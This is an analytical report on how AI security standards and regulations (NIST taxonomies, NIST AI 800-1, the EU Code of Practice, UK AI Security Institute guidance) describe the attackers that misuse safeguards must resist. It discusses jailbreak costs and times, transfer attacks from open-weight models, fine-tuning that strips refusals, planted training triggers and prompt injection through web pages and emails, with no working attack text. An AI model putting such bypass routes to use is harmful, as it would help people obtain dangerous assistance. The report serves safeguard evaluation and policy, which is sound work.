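# How AI security standards and regulations describe the attacker that misuse safeguards must resist

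## What an adversary specification contains and what makes it binding

Misuse safeguards are technical measures that stop users from getting seriously harmful help from an AI model, for instance with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Common safeguards are refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down such requests, filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring that leads to account bans. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model give a blocked answer anyway, and a universal jailbreak does so across many harmful requests. An adversary specification describes the attacker a safeguard must resist. Governments, standards bodies and developers all write these specifications, which vary widely in detail and legal weight.

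Suppose a developer adds a new filter to its chatbot. A curious novice tries to get around it for an hour and gives up, but a skilled team gets through after a week. Whether the filter works depends on which kind of attacker the developer built it to stop. If the developer never specified this, it can choose whichever verdict is more favorable.

Two tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 produced different results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), writing for the research organisation FAR.AI in *AI Security Leaderboard*, also attacked the model but found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks or for any of the weapons they asked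 about. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the Institute's finding, which may explain part of the difference. The attackers also differed, because Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts an attack to the target's responses, while people who spend six hours on a single system presumably adapt throughout.

### The six parts and the success criterion

A full specification has six parts, plus a success criterion that defines what counts as a break. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) fills in nearly all of them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting. This one can be exact because its developer and assistant are imaginary, and most of the examples here come from it.

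- Goal: the harm the attacker is after. The safety case narrows a broad category such as cyber offence to one pathway, such as writing a computer virus.
- Access: what the attacker can touch. The attacker in the safety case can send the assistant any input. Others might fine-tune the model, tamper with its training data or hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.
- Knowledge: what the attacker knows about the system, from everything (white-box) to almost nothing (black-box). The developer's testers get at least as much information about the safeguards as a real attacker would have.
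- Skill: what the attacker can do unaided. The attacker is a "novice", with little or no experience in the field concerned.
- Resources: time and money. The novice has less than $30,000, and only an effort of more than two weeks counts as an attempt.
- Number: how many attackers there are, or how many attempts they make. The safety case assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, which experts estimate.
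- Success criterion: how much harmful help counts as a break. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain of misuse.

Changing a single entry, such as the attacker's goal or access to the model's weights, can change the result a great deal. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that, on the same model, expert testers needed about ten minutes to develop a universal jailbreak for a non-biological kind of misuse and about five hours for biological misuse. The same experts needed about twenty minutes on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and five hours on a well-defended closed one. The second comparison is less clean because it involves two different models, but the mechanism is clear, since an attacker with the weights can switch off some of the safeguards.

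Skill is harder to specify than the one-line entry suggests, partly because technical knowledge, such as chemistry, and jailbreaking are separate skills, and an attacker may have only one of them. The novice in the safety case lacks the technical knowledge, but the definition doesn't specify the novice's jailbreaking skill. Timm and colleagues measured how much jailbreaking skill matters by testing 1,000 jailbreaks assembled at random from a pool of known techniques and 500 that experts composed from the same pool. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert ones were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231.

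Novices can also use attacks that experts have developed. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its expert broke the older one in ten minutes using a publicly known vulnerability. The newer one took over seven hours and a novel attack, and the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop anything similar. Once someone has posted the attack online, however, a novice only has to find it. A specification that names a novice therefore has to state whether this novice can use what experts have published. Clymer and colleagues choose the stricter test for the developer, allowing their testers to search the internet for jailbreaks and to buy them on the dark web with as much money as a novice would have.

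The attacker's budget needs the same care. In FAR.AI's test, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would cost at least $14,000. That is about half of the $30,000 that the novice in the safety case may have in the bank. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. The true cost could be far higher, or no such jailbreak may exist, so the estimate is no reason to think that either model would fail at $30,000. But the test leaves open whether an attacker with that much money, whom other researchers place at the bottom of the scale, could succeed.

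The success criterion can understate or overstate how much an attacker gains. Timm and colleagues would not count a jailbreak that works on 70% of requests as universal, though it would be enough for an attacker who needs only a few of the answers it yields. Conversely, a model may comply and still be of little use. The AI Security Institute cautions that its compliance rates do not capture whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have followed it. Clymer and colleagues partly address this by grading each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards), but a wrong answer can still score 1 if the model without safeguards would have been just as wrong.

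Number may look like an afterthought. In the risk model of Clymer and colleagues it multiplies everything else:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected harm per year, a the expected number of attempts per year, and D the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. Safeguards enter through p, because they cost the attacker time:

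p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

An attacker who needs r answers and can make Q requests a day would need r/Q days with an unprotected model. Evading the safeguards for those r requests adds E(r) days. If a novice needs 30 answers and can make three requests a day, the work takes ten days with an unprotected model. If evasion adds 20 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 30 instead of day 10, and novices who quit before day 30 never reach it.

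When the same formula is applied to the skilled team, E(r) shrinks because the team is good at evasion, the curve f(t) stretches because the team is patient, and a probably falls because there are fewer such teams than curious amateurs. R therefore changes, perhaps greatly, even though the safeguard is the same. Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so its output deserves only limited trust. The model is useful here because R cannot be calculated until someone has described the attacker.

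### The weight thief and the misuser

Writing on AI security often conflates two attackers. One steals the model weights, and may be an outside hacker or an employee with access to the servers. The other is a user with an account who works only through the ordinary interface and asks the model for something the developer does not want it to provide.

Few defences work against both model theft and misuse. To prevent theft, a developer secures its servers and vets its staff. In its account of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the professional association ASIS lists background checks on people who could reach unreleased model parameters. To prevent misuse, a developer uses refusal training, filters and bans.

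People still have good reason to discuss theft and misuse together. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines. The AI Security Institute explains that an attacker can then use basic techniques to cheaply remove the trained-in refusals and can disable any additional monitoring, while the developer can no longer patch weaknesses. Theft is thus the most thorough way round a misuse safeguard, so a developer that worries about misuse has to worry about theft as well. But a developer's promise to keep out thieves is little evidence that its safeguards will resist misuse by users. A company may be able to keep its weights from a well-funded criminal group even if a teenager can bypass its chatbot's safeguards with a prompt from a forum.

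The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a five-step procedure for developers, covers misuse safeguards and explicitly excludes the security measures that prevent model theft. The distinction is less clear for customers of a fine-tuning service. They are users with an account and a contract, but they can also alter the model's behaviour by training it further. A specification therefore has to state what access they have, because the word "user" alone does not convey it.

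### What gives a specification legal force

A description of an attacker constrains a developer only if the developer has some reason to follow it. That reason is weakest for a research taxonomy, which defines terms and sets no requirements that a developer could breach. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attackers by goal, access and knowledge for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and they state that their document does not have "the force or effect of law". They want it to inform later standards, so its vocabulary may well appear in more binding texts.

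Voluntary guidance goes further and recommends conduct. Examples are the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* and the AI Security Institute's principles. The principles advise developers to write down what their safeguards must achieve and call it "valuable" to add the threat actors they have in mind. Developers choose those threat actors themselves, and they break no rule if they skip the exercise. FAR.AI's test comes with a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", which has no more legal force than the guidance because a private organisation wrote it and no law refers to it.

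A voluntary code has more influence when it is tied to a law. The main example is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was drafted by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts. A company may decline to sign the Code, but the EU AI Act still applies to it, and it must then show compliance in some other way. The legal benefit of signing is a little unclear. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as showing compliance. The Code is more cautious and states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

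Strictly speaking, the presumption of conformity belongs to a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow it, but those that do are presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers unless someone shows otherwise. If such a standard described an attacker, developers would have a strong reason to test against that attacker and little legal reason to test against a more dangerous one.

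The EU AI Act is a statute, so it ranks above all of these and binds providers whether or not they sign anything. Article 55(1) sets out four duties for providers of the most capable models, which the EU currently takes to be those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to such models), report serious incidents, and secure the model against digital and physical intrusion.

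Requirements with more legal force are not necessarily more definite. CSET calls the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should carry out these duties, and the duty to mitigate systemic risk is an example. Suppose two providers have equally capable models. One spends an afternoon testing its filters against amateurs with a list of old jailbreaks, finds that the filters hold, and records the risk as mitigated. The other hires specialists for a month, finds three universal jailbreaks, and spends the following month fixing them. Both can claim to have assessed and mitigated the risk. A regulator might well think the first effort inadequate, but would have to argue that from general wording, because the duty does not specify which attacker providers should test against. The Code of Practice adds a good deal of procedure but leaves providers to write their own risk scenarios and criteria for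 acceptable risk.

The most exact description of an attacker so far, a novice with less than $30,000 and more than two weeks available, comes from a research paper that is not binding. The duty that binds every provider of the largest models in the EU does not describe an attacker. Does any binding text in Europe, the United States or China specify the attacker that a misuse safeguard must withstand, and if none does, who chooses?

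## Attacker goals, access and knowledge in the NIST taxonomy

NIST's taxonomy covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. The taxonomy is not binding, but Vassilev and colleagues wrote it to give later standards a common language, so it is a sensible place to look for a description of the attacker. It does not define a scale of attackers. If it did, a law could refer to a level on it.

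NIST AI 100-2e2025, the March 2025 edition of the taxonomy, sorts each attack along five dimensions: the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and what the attacker knows. It treats predictive systems, such as spam filters and face recognition, separately from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. Chatbots are generative, so the generative half of the taxonomy matters most for misuse safeguards.

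The NIST taxonomy excludes attacks on the computers that run a model, which it leaves to ordinary cybersecurity. It therefore covers someone who tries to reconstruct parts of a model by sending it queries, but not a thief who hacks into a server to copy the weights. Researchers have used queries to reconstruct a single layer of some commercial models, which is far short of the whole model.

### Four goals

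For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four things an attacker may want.

- Availability breakdown: the attacker stops other people from getting timely use of the system. Someone might overload a shop's chatbot so that customers wait minutes for an answer.
- Integrity violation: the attacker makes the system produce output that serves the attacker instead of its proper purpose. A dishonest seller might plant text on a web page so that a shopping assistant reading the page recommends a fraudulent product.
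- Privacy compromise: the attacker obtains restricted information, such as personal data, confidential documents or details of the model itself. A chatbot might reveal a stranger's email address from its training data.
- Misuse enablement: the attacker gets around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. A user might get a chatbot to give instructions that its refusal training should have blocked.

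Availability, integrity and privacy are long-standing concerns of computer security, and attacks on them usually harm the system's owner or users. In misuse enablement, the user is often the attacker, and the people harmed may never have used the system.

The definition of misuse enablement depends on the restrictions set by the model's owner. Suppose one developer trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents and another does not. If the same person asks both models the same question about nerve agents, this is an attempted attack on the first model but ordinary use of the second, which has no restriction to get around. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to classify ways of getting around restrictions. It works less well as a description of a dangerous person, whose intentions are the same in both cases. A developer could also reduce the number of "attacks" on its model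 by restricting less.

An attacker achieves the goal of misuse enablement by getting past the model's restrictions, whatever the output is for. Vassilev and colleagues classify these attacks without specifying the kinds of misuse that developers want to prevent. They explain that the techniques for getting past restrictions are often the same across different models and kinds of misuse.

The techniques are similar enough to group together, but they can take very different amounts of work. The AI Security Institute's testers needed far longer to jailbreak a model for biological misuse than for another kind of misuse. A developer that claimed to resist "misuse enablement" would not be saying which kind it meant. Clymer and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by naming the harm in their safety case.

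### Four capabilities

The taxonomy uses "capabilities" to mean what the attacker can control. The term is a little misleading, since it does not describe how able the attacker is.

An attacker with training data control can insert or change some of the examples from which a model learns, for instance by publishing doctored web pages that a developer later collects. Anyone with an account has query access, which means they can send the model inputs and read its outputs. An attacker with resource control can change material the system reads while it works. The sender of an email has this kind of control over an assistant that will summarise the recipient's inbox. An attacker with model control can change the model's parameters, through a public fine-tuning service or by downloading openly available weights.

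In their diagram of attacks on generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues place all four attacker capabilities, not just query access, around the misuse goal. An attacker who can tamper with the training data, for example, might leave a hidden trigger in the model that later works as a universal jailbreak. A safeguard that blocks every prompt a tester thinks of could still fail against that attacker.

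Query access also varies between services. Some let users adjust how the model generates text or see the probability the model assigned to each word, while others return only the finished answer. Vassilev and colleagues note that a developer can weaken some attacks by withholding these features or limiting the number of queries, though this also makes the service less useful to legitimate users.

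Developers therefore determine part of the attacker description when they choose how to release a product. If a developer publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them has model control. If it offers only a chat window, an outsider normally has query access and little else. Outsiders can check this part of an adversary specification fairly easily, because it follows from what the developer sells or gives away.

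### White-box, gray-box and black-box knowledge

Vassilev and colleagues treat knowledge as a separate dimension, and for this one they provide something like a scale. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and uses the same interface as everyone else. A gray-box attacker falls between the two, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have the parameters but not the training data.

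The NIST taxonomy calls black-box attacks the most practical because the attacker needs only the normal interface. The label doesn't indicate how often such attacks succeed or how much damage they do. The taxonomy describes white-box attacks as resting on very strong assumptions about what the attacker knows, and few real attackers know that much. The main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case. A defence that holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system should also hold against one with the same skill and resources who knows less. If a defence has faced only attackers who know little about the system, it may have held only because of what they didn't know.

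The history of the field supports this caution. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and others have then broken those defences with stronger attacks. One team got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another defeated thirteen defences by tailoring its attacks to each one. Much of this work concerned predictive models, such as image classifiers, so the numbers don't apply to chatbots. But people testing chatbot defences could easily make the same mistake of choosing an attacker who makes the defence look good.

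The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues classes adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, as white-box attacks. This treats knowledge of the defence and knowledge of the model as one, though an attacker can have either without the other. For example, a user of a hosted chatbot who has read the developer's published account of its filters, and learned more about them from a few hundred refusals, may know the defence quite well without having seen the model's weights. Gray-box is probably the best label for this user, but the taxonomy's examples of gray-box knowledge concern architecture, parameters and data, and none concerns safeguards. For misuse, knowledge of the safeguards may well matter more than knowledge of the training data.

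An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge. Some jailbreaks that work on one model also work on others, so an attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open-weight model, whose internals they can fully inspect, and then try it on a closed one. They are still a black-box attacker with respect to the closed model, but that label is a poor indication of how much preparation went into the attack.

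### One person with three kinds of access

A person who wants help with a chemical weapon might first open an account with a public chatbot, then sign up for a service that lets customers fine-tune the model, and then download a similar model with open weights. The table applies the NIST labels to each situation, assuming that the person fine-tunes the model wherever possible and that the developer has tried to restrict this kind of help.

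| | Public chatbot | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Misuse enablement | Misuse enablement | Misuse enablement |
| Capability | Query access | Model control and query access | Model control and query access |
| Knowledge | Black-box | Black-box or gray-box | Gray-box or white-box |
| Stage | Deployment | Training | Training |
| Attack class | Jailbreak | Fine-tuning circumvention | Fine-tuning circumvention |

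When the attacker moves from the chatbot to the fine-tuning service, the capability, the stage and the class of attack change, but the goal stays the same. The stage changes because Vassilev and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of training, even when a customer does it long after the model's release. They use "fine-tuning circumvention" to mean further training that removes a model's refusals or other built-in safeguards.

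Moving from the fine-tuning service to open weights changes only the knowledge label, but it is arguably the most serious step for the developer. A developer that runs a fine-tuning service can filter requests, ban users and inspect customers' training data. It has none of these controls over someone who holds the weights, so it must rely on what it did before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or trying to make the model "unlearn" it. The NIST taxonomy warns that removing material may reduce a model's general abilities, and that researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned information.

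Both positions still count as model control, because in both the attacker can change the model's parameters. But a fine-tuning customer changes them on the developer's machines, where the developer can monitor the process, while someone who holds the weights can change them without oversight. A standard that required safeguards to withstand "an attacker with model control" would need to specify which attacker it meant. Otherwise a developer could test its fine-tuning service, find that its screening stops the attack, and claim a result that would not apply to open weights.

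The knowledge label is also ambiguous for open-weight models. In their general definitions, Vassilev and colleagues place an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data in the gray-box range. That describes most people who download an open-weight model, since few developers publish details of their training data. Yet elsewhere they write that open-weight models offer "ready white-box access". Language-model researchers commonly use "white-box" in this looser sense, so in a research paper this is a minor inconsistency. In a binding text it would matter more, because "white-box testing" could mean testing by someone with only the weights or by someone with both the weights and the training data.

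### What is missing from the labels

With the same access, none of the labels in the chatbot column would change if the user had a doctorate in chemistry, a million-dollar budget and a year to spend, or if there were ten thousand users instead of one. A bored teenager and a well-funded team of specialists both count as black-box attackers with query access who seek misuse enablement through a jailbreak.

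The NIST taxonomy covers the attacker's access and knowledge but only part of the attacker's goal, because it leaves out the harm the attacker wants to cause. It has no dimension for the attacker's skill, money or time, or for the number of attackers. It also sets no success criterion and no level of attacker that safeguards must resist.

Some real cases in the taxonomy show why attackers' numbers and skill matter. ID.me, a company that checks people's identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Prosecutors later described a man who had used various wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had trouble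 classifying and identified 100 that attackers had disguised. These attackers used simple image edits rather than the mathematical methods common in the research literature.

Vassilev and colleagues classify all of this as evasion, the same class as a laboratory attack that takes weeks of expert work. That grouping is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but a company would spend its security budget differently against 80,000 attempts by people in masks than against one highly skilled mathematician.

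The NIST taxonomy recognises that an attacker's effort matters. It warns that current evaluations may miss weaknesses open to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck", and that motivated attackers with ample resources can get past some defences against model extraction. It also reports a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, there are prompts that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack, and an attacker's success depends partly on the effort needed to find such a prompt. The result doesn't show how long that would take, and a separate filter might still catch the output.

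If training of this kind can't rule out a successful prompt, it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to find one. Vassilev and colleagues come close to this view. They defend testing before release partly because it can make attacks take more effort than would-be attackers are able or willing to put in. Whether a safeguard is good enough then depends on who the attackers are and how much effort they will make. By this reasoning, an account of the attacker that omits effort is missing a central element.

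The document is voluntary and creates no legal standard or defence, so a company in court couldn't clear itself merely by showing that it had used the NIST categories. The authors don't recommend how much risk is acceptable, because they think this depends too much on the setting. They also deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide whether to build or use a system in light of the attacks.

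NIST announced the new edition of its taxonomy as a revision of voluntary guidelines. Digital Policy Alert's database of government measures, however, lists it under "Cybersecurity regulation" and marks it as adopted, in an entry titled *Published updated NIST Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning Threats (NIST.AI.100-2 E2025)*. Someone searching that database for AI security rules might mistake the guidelines for binding rules.

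### From "abuse" to "misuse enablement"

The treatment of misuse changed a good deal between editions. Vassilev and colleagues released a first draft for comment in March 2023, and NIST published the finished edition in January 2024, though it is numbered e2023. The fourth attacker goal in that edition was "abuse violations", in which an attacker diverts a system from its intended use to serve the attacker's own ends.

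They also gave examples of the harm. Attackers might use a model to promote hate speech, to produce media that incites violence against a particular group, or to scale up cyberattacks. Their list of reasons for jailbreaking a model included propaganda, sexual content, malicious code and phishing messages. Chemical and biological weapons appeared in neither list. Even so, the examples made the attacker's goal more concrete than it is now.

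The older category also muddled two problems a developer might want to prevent, users seeking harmful help and outsiders turning a chatbot against its own users. Examples of the second included researchers using planted material to make Bing Chat deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and chatbots steering users to malicious websites.

In the 2025 edition, this second kind of attack falls mostly under integrity violation, and misuse enablement covers people who get around the owner's restrictions. This is an improvement for anyone concerned with misuse safeguards, which now have a category that fits them, but the definition no longer lists the harms. Two new authors joined for this edition, Maia Hamin of what was then the US AI Safety Institute and Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute. Their institutes' interest in misuse may have contributed to the change, though the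 document does not record who proposed it.

The attacker capabilities listed for generative AI also changed between the two editions. In 2025, model control replaced source code control, which meant that the attacker could alter the software used to build or run a model. The 2024 edition had listed model control among attacks on predictive systems, with examples such as planting hidden triggers or corrupting a model that several parties were training together. Its generative list had no obvious place for someone with a fine-tuning account or a set of open weights. It discussed fine-tuning mainly as something that might weaken a model's safety training when a business customised the model. The 2025 edition also describes fine-tuning as a way to remove the safeguards on purpose.

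This revision took fourteen months, and the authors say NIST intends to update the document again as attacks develop. The March 2025 edition still appears to be current. The entry for Vassilev and colleagues in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, a public catalogue of national AI policies, described that edition when an analyst last updated it on 17 May 2026. This is decent but not conclusive evidence, because a catalogue can lag behind new editions.

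### Whether a vocabulary should set levels

The NIST taxonomy is meant to define terms so that people use them consistently, so it may seem unfair to criticise it for not setting a standard. A single required level of attacker would also make little sense across everything the document covers, from spam filters to systems that could help with a weapon. Such levels belong in documents that recommend conduct, such as NIST's AI 800-1 on misuse risk or its security control overlays for AI.

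I think this reply justifies leaving out the level of attacker that safeguards must resist, but it doesn't explain why the taxonomy has no terms for an attacker's time, money and skill. The Beaufort scale defines a force 10 wind, and a building code can then specify the force a roof must withstand. The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box already work in roughly this way for an attacker's knowledge. The taxonomy could offer similar terms for time, money and skill and still leave the choice of level to others.

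The taxonomy can reasonably leave out domain skills such as chemistry, which have nothing to do with machine learning. Leaving out time and cost is harder to justify, because they are properties of the attack itself. Vassilev and colleagues report such a figure for predictive systems, where recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Any particular figure will go out of date as attacks and defences improve, but the same unit can still be used to measure new attacks.

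The NIST taxonomy advises researchers to test new defences against strong adaptive attacks and to try in earnest to break their own work. This is good advice, but it covers only what the attacker knows and how determined the tester is, and includes no measure of the attacker's resources. The taxonomy also criticises the field for results that are routinely impossible to compare because researchers start from different assumptions. Shared terms for attackers' effort would remove some of that difficulty.

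The gap would matter if a regulator adopted the taxonomy's terms unchanged. Suppose a rule required developers to test their safeguards against black-box attackers with query access who seek misuse enablement. A brief test by amateurs would satisfy the rule just as well as a long one by specialists. To rule out the weaker test, the regulator would have to specify the attacker's skill, time and budget itself.

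## Attacker profiles and effort estimates in US and UK government guidance

The US and UK governments have each published voluntary guidance on describing the people who might misuse an AI model. The US guidance, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), covers the attacker's skill, time and money, which the NIST taxonomy leaves out. In the UK, the AI Security Institute set out a procedure for testing safeguards, then worked with outside researchers on estimating harm from the test results.

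A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data. NIST calls such a model "dual-use" if it performs very well at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public safety, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A model with safeguards still counts, because the definition is based on what the model could do without them.

The guidance has seven objectives, from identifying misuse risks before training to disclosing how the developer managed them. For each objective, NIST suggests practices and lists records that a developer could keep. Developers may choose other practices, ideally explaining why they work at least as well.

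### How a developer builds a threat profile

The developer starts by forecasting what the planned model will be able to do, mainly by looking at similar models already in use. From that forecast it draws up a list of threat profiles, which are short descriptions of how someone might use the model to cause harm. Each has four parts. For a model that is good at chemistry, a developer might fill them in like this:

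- Malicious task: obtaining a known toxic chemical.
- Threat actor: one person with malicious intent, limited expertise and little money.
- Use of the model: asking for help whenever a step goes wrong.
- Mechanism of harm: releasing the chemical in a crowded station.

The example is invented, but its attacker and setting resemble those in NIST's illustrations. The developer should also break the attack into a chain of tasks and judge how much the model would help with each. A chatbot may explain a procedure well but can't supply a laboratory, and if the attacker has no way to get one, better explanations of the other tasks add little risk.

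One capability can call for several profiles. The guidance gives the example of automated searching for software vulnerabilities, which a criminal organisation and a nation state would use in different ways. NIST asks the developer to record how it chose its profiles, why it thinks they cover enough, and how it will add new ones. This record, which the developer writes itself, is the main check against the developer leaving out an inconvenient attacker.

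For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The developer considers attackers' motivation, willingness and capacity, and how many there may be. The estimate covers marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what attackers could already do with other tools.

Looking at marginal risk shifts attention towards weaker attackers, because a professional laboratory that can already make a pathogen gains little from a chatbot. An amateur may learn a great deal from one but still fail. The largest added risk could come from someone in between, such as a trained biologist working outside their own field.

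### Matching the red team to the attacker

A red team attacks a system on the developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. NIST advises developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the attacker in the profile. If the team falls short, the developer can give it more resources, more access to the model or an easier task.

If the profile describes a group with six months to spend and the developer can pay its red team for only three weeks, the developer could split the attack into pieces and have the team work on the hardest one. It could also show the team why the filter blocked each request, which a real attacker wouldn't see. There is no agreed way to convert this help into weeks of an attacker's time, so the developer has to judge whether it makes up for the shorter test.

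The red team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would and have no incentives that conflict with its task. The developer should consider waiving its terms of service so that the team can work without legal risk. NIST suggests considering every level of access an attacker might have, from an ordinary account to the model's code and parameters, and finding the lowest one at which the red team succeeds. This is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because it can show the developer which product to restrict, for example if the team fails with an ordinary account but succeeds through a fine-tuning service.

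For every exercise, the developer should record the goal, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time the team had. An outsider could use those records to reconstruct most of an adversary specification, even if the developer never wrote one.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a US digital rights group, commented on the first draft that developers should include subject-matter experts in red teams, teach red teams the common ways of bypassing safeguards, and test models in realistic deployment settings. The second draft recommends domain expertise, a realistic setting, and picking people who are able to succeed at the task, but it doesn't recommend training in known jailbreak methods. Such training might still matter a good deal, given how far experts outperformed random assembly in FAR.AI's test.

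Chan and Anderljung, in *GovAI Comments on NIST AI 800 1*, also asked NIST to specify what constitutes a dual-use foundation model, and therefore which developers the guidance covers. The definition in the second draft includes models that someone could "easily" modify to be dangerous. Whether a modification is easy depends on who is making it, so a developer has to assume some attacker to tell whether the guidance applies.

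NIST acknowledges that imitating an attacker is hard. A developer may be unable to reproduce the time, infrastructure or niche expertise that a malicious group has. A fully realistic test could also be dangerous or unethical, for example if it required making a volatile substance to find out whether a chatbot's instructions work. Test results may not apply to real situations, and there are few methods for judging whether a safeguard is adequate outside the laboratory.

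After testing, the developer estimates how much risk remains with its safeguards in place and decides whether to release the model. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, partly because attackers keep learning after release. It suggests a larger margin when the risk is more severe or less certain. The developer then records why the remaining risk is within its own tolerance. The developer therefore chooses both the attacker and how much risk to accept from that attacker.

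### Chemical and biological attackers

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft added two long appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. These contain the guidance's most detailed descriptions of attackers.

The chemical and biological appendix separates states, which often have expert scientists and specialised facilities, from everyone else. It then offers three illustrative profiles of non-state attackers:

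- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities;
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD in a relevant field of biology;
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources.

Developers can assess each attacker's scientific skill, available time, ability to obtain materials, and ability to use AI models. NIST counts bypassing safeguards and fine-tuning a model as part of the ability to use AI models. A profile can therefore describe someone who is poor at chemistry but good at jailbreaking.

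The profiles include no figures, so "some funding" could mean $5,000 or $5 million. NIST says only that developers could consider these profiles, so a developer that uses none of them has not departed from the guidance. It also reserves detailed profiles mainly for models that may advance what malicious actors can do with chemical or biological agents. For other models, a simpler comparison with existing models is usually enough.

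In the appendix, NIST suggests that government agencies can provide developers with suitable threat profiles, because developers know what their models can do but agencies know more about real threats and past incidents. An agency would also have no commercial interest in releasing the model. But the guidance doesn't oblige agencies to offer profiles or developers to accept them, and the public might never see them. NIST considers broad categories of attacker reasonable to publish but advises more care with detailed profiles.

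An attacker profile also affects how a developer measures the help a model gives. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. NIST wants participants to match the attacker in expertise and, if the study simulates malicious use, in the time they have. If researchers simulate a project of several weeks in a few hours, they should scale down the task accordingly.

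NIST suggests paying particular attention to participants in these studies who do unusually well, because they may represent a serious risk even when the average improvement is modest. If one novice in fifty benefits greatly, a study with twenty participants will probably not include such a person, but a public chatbot with millions of users will have many of them.

The choice of attacker also affects how much a developer spends. NIST says that basic access restrictions and identity checks can manage many chemical and biological risks by keeping out unsophisticated attackers. It adds that a developer may not need the highest level of security for its model weights unless its assessment identifies sophisticated attackers with ample resources. This advice is sensible if the assessment is honest, but it also means a developer can save a lot of money by leaving such attackers out of its assessment.

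### Cyber attackers

There are too many kinds of hackers for a developer to profile each one, so NIST suggests grouping them by motivation and sophistication, as cybersecurity professionals already do. The usual first step is to separate hackers linked to nation states from criminals who want money. Developers can then divide each group further, for example by separating attackers who build their own tools or use zero-day exploits, which rely on flaws still unknown to the software's maker, from those who depend on ready-made tools. In the appendix, NIST also mentions brokers who sell access to other people's systems, politically motivated "hacktivists", and individuals who simply want to do damage.

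A model might help these groups through automation, accessibility and attainment. Automation lets an attacker carry out more attacks with the same resources, and accessibility lets more people attempt attacks. Both would increase the number of attempts, a, in the formula from Clymer and colleagues. Attainment would increase p, the chance that each attack succeeds.

In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's working time, so each attack takes 80% as long as before. The attacker can then carry out 25% more attacks (1/0.8 = 1.25). If that kind of crime already causes $100 million of damage a year, the model would add $25 million. The dollar figures are invented for this report.

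The true effect could be smaller, because each additional target may be harder to break into than the last. It could also be larger, because cheaper attacks may appeal to more people. NIST acknowledges both possibilities and says there is no agreed method for this kind of estimate.

The cyber appendix also notes that running a model for longer, or many times, often improves its performance, so testers may want to approximate what a real attacker would spend. A model's usefulness also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Someone testing malicious code on their own computer can fail a hundred times without consequence, but someone attacking a closely monitored network may get only one attempt. A model with a 5% success rate could be very useful to the first attacker and nearly useless to the second.

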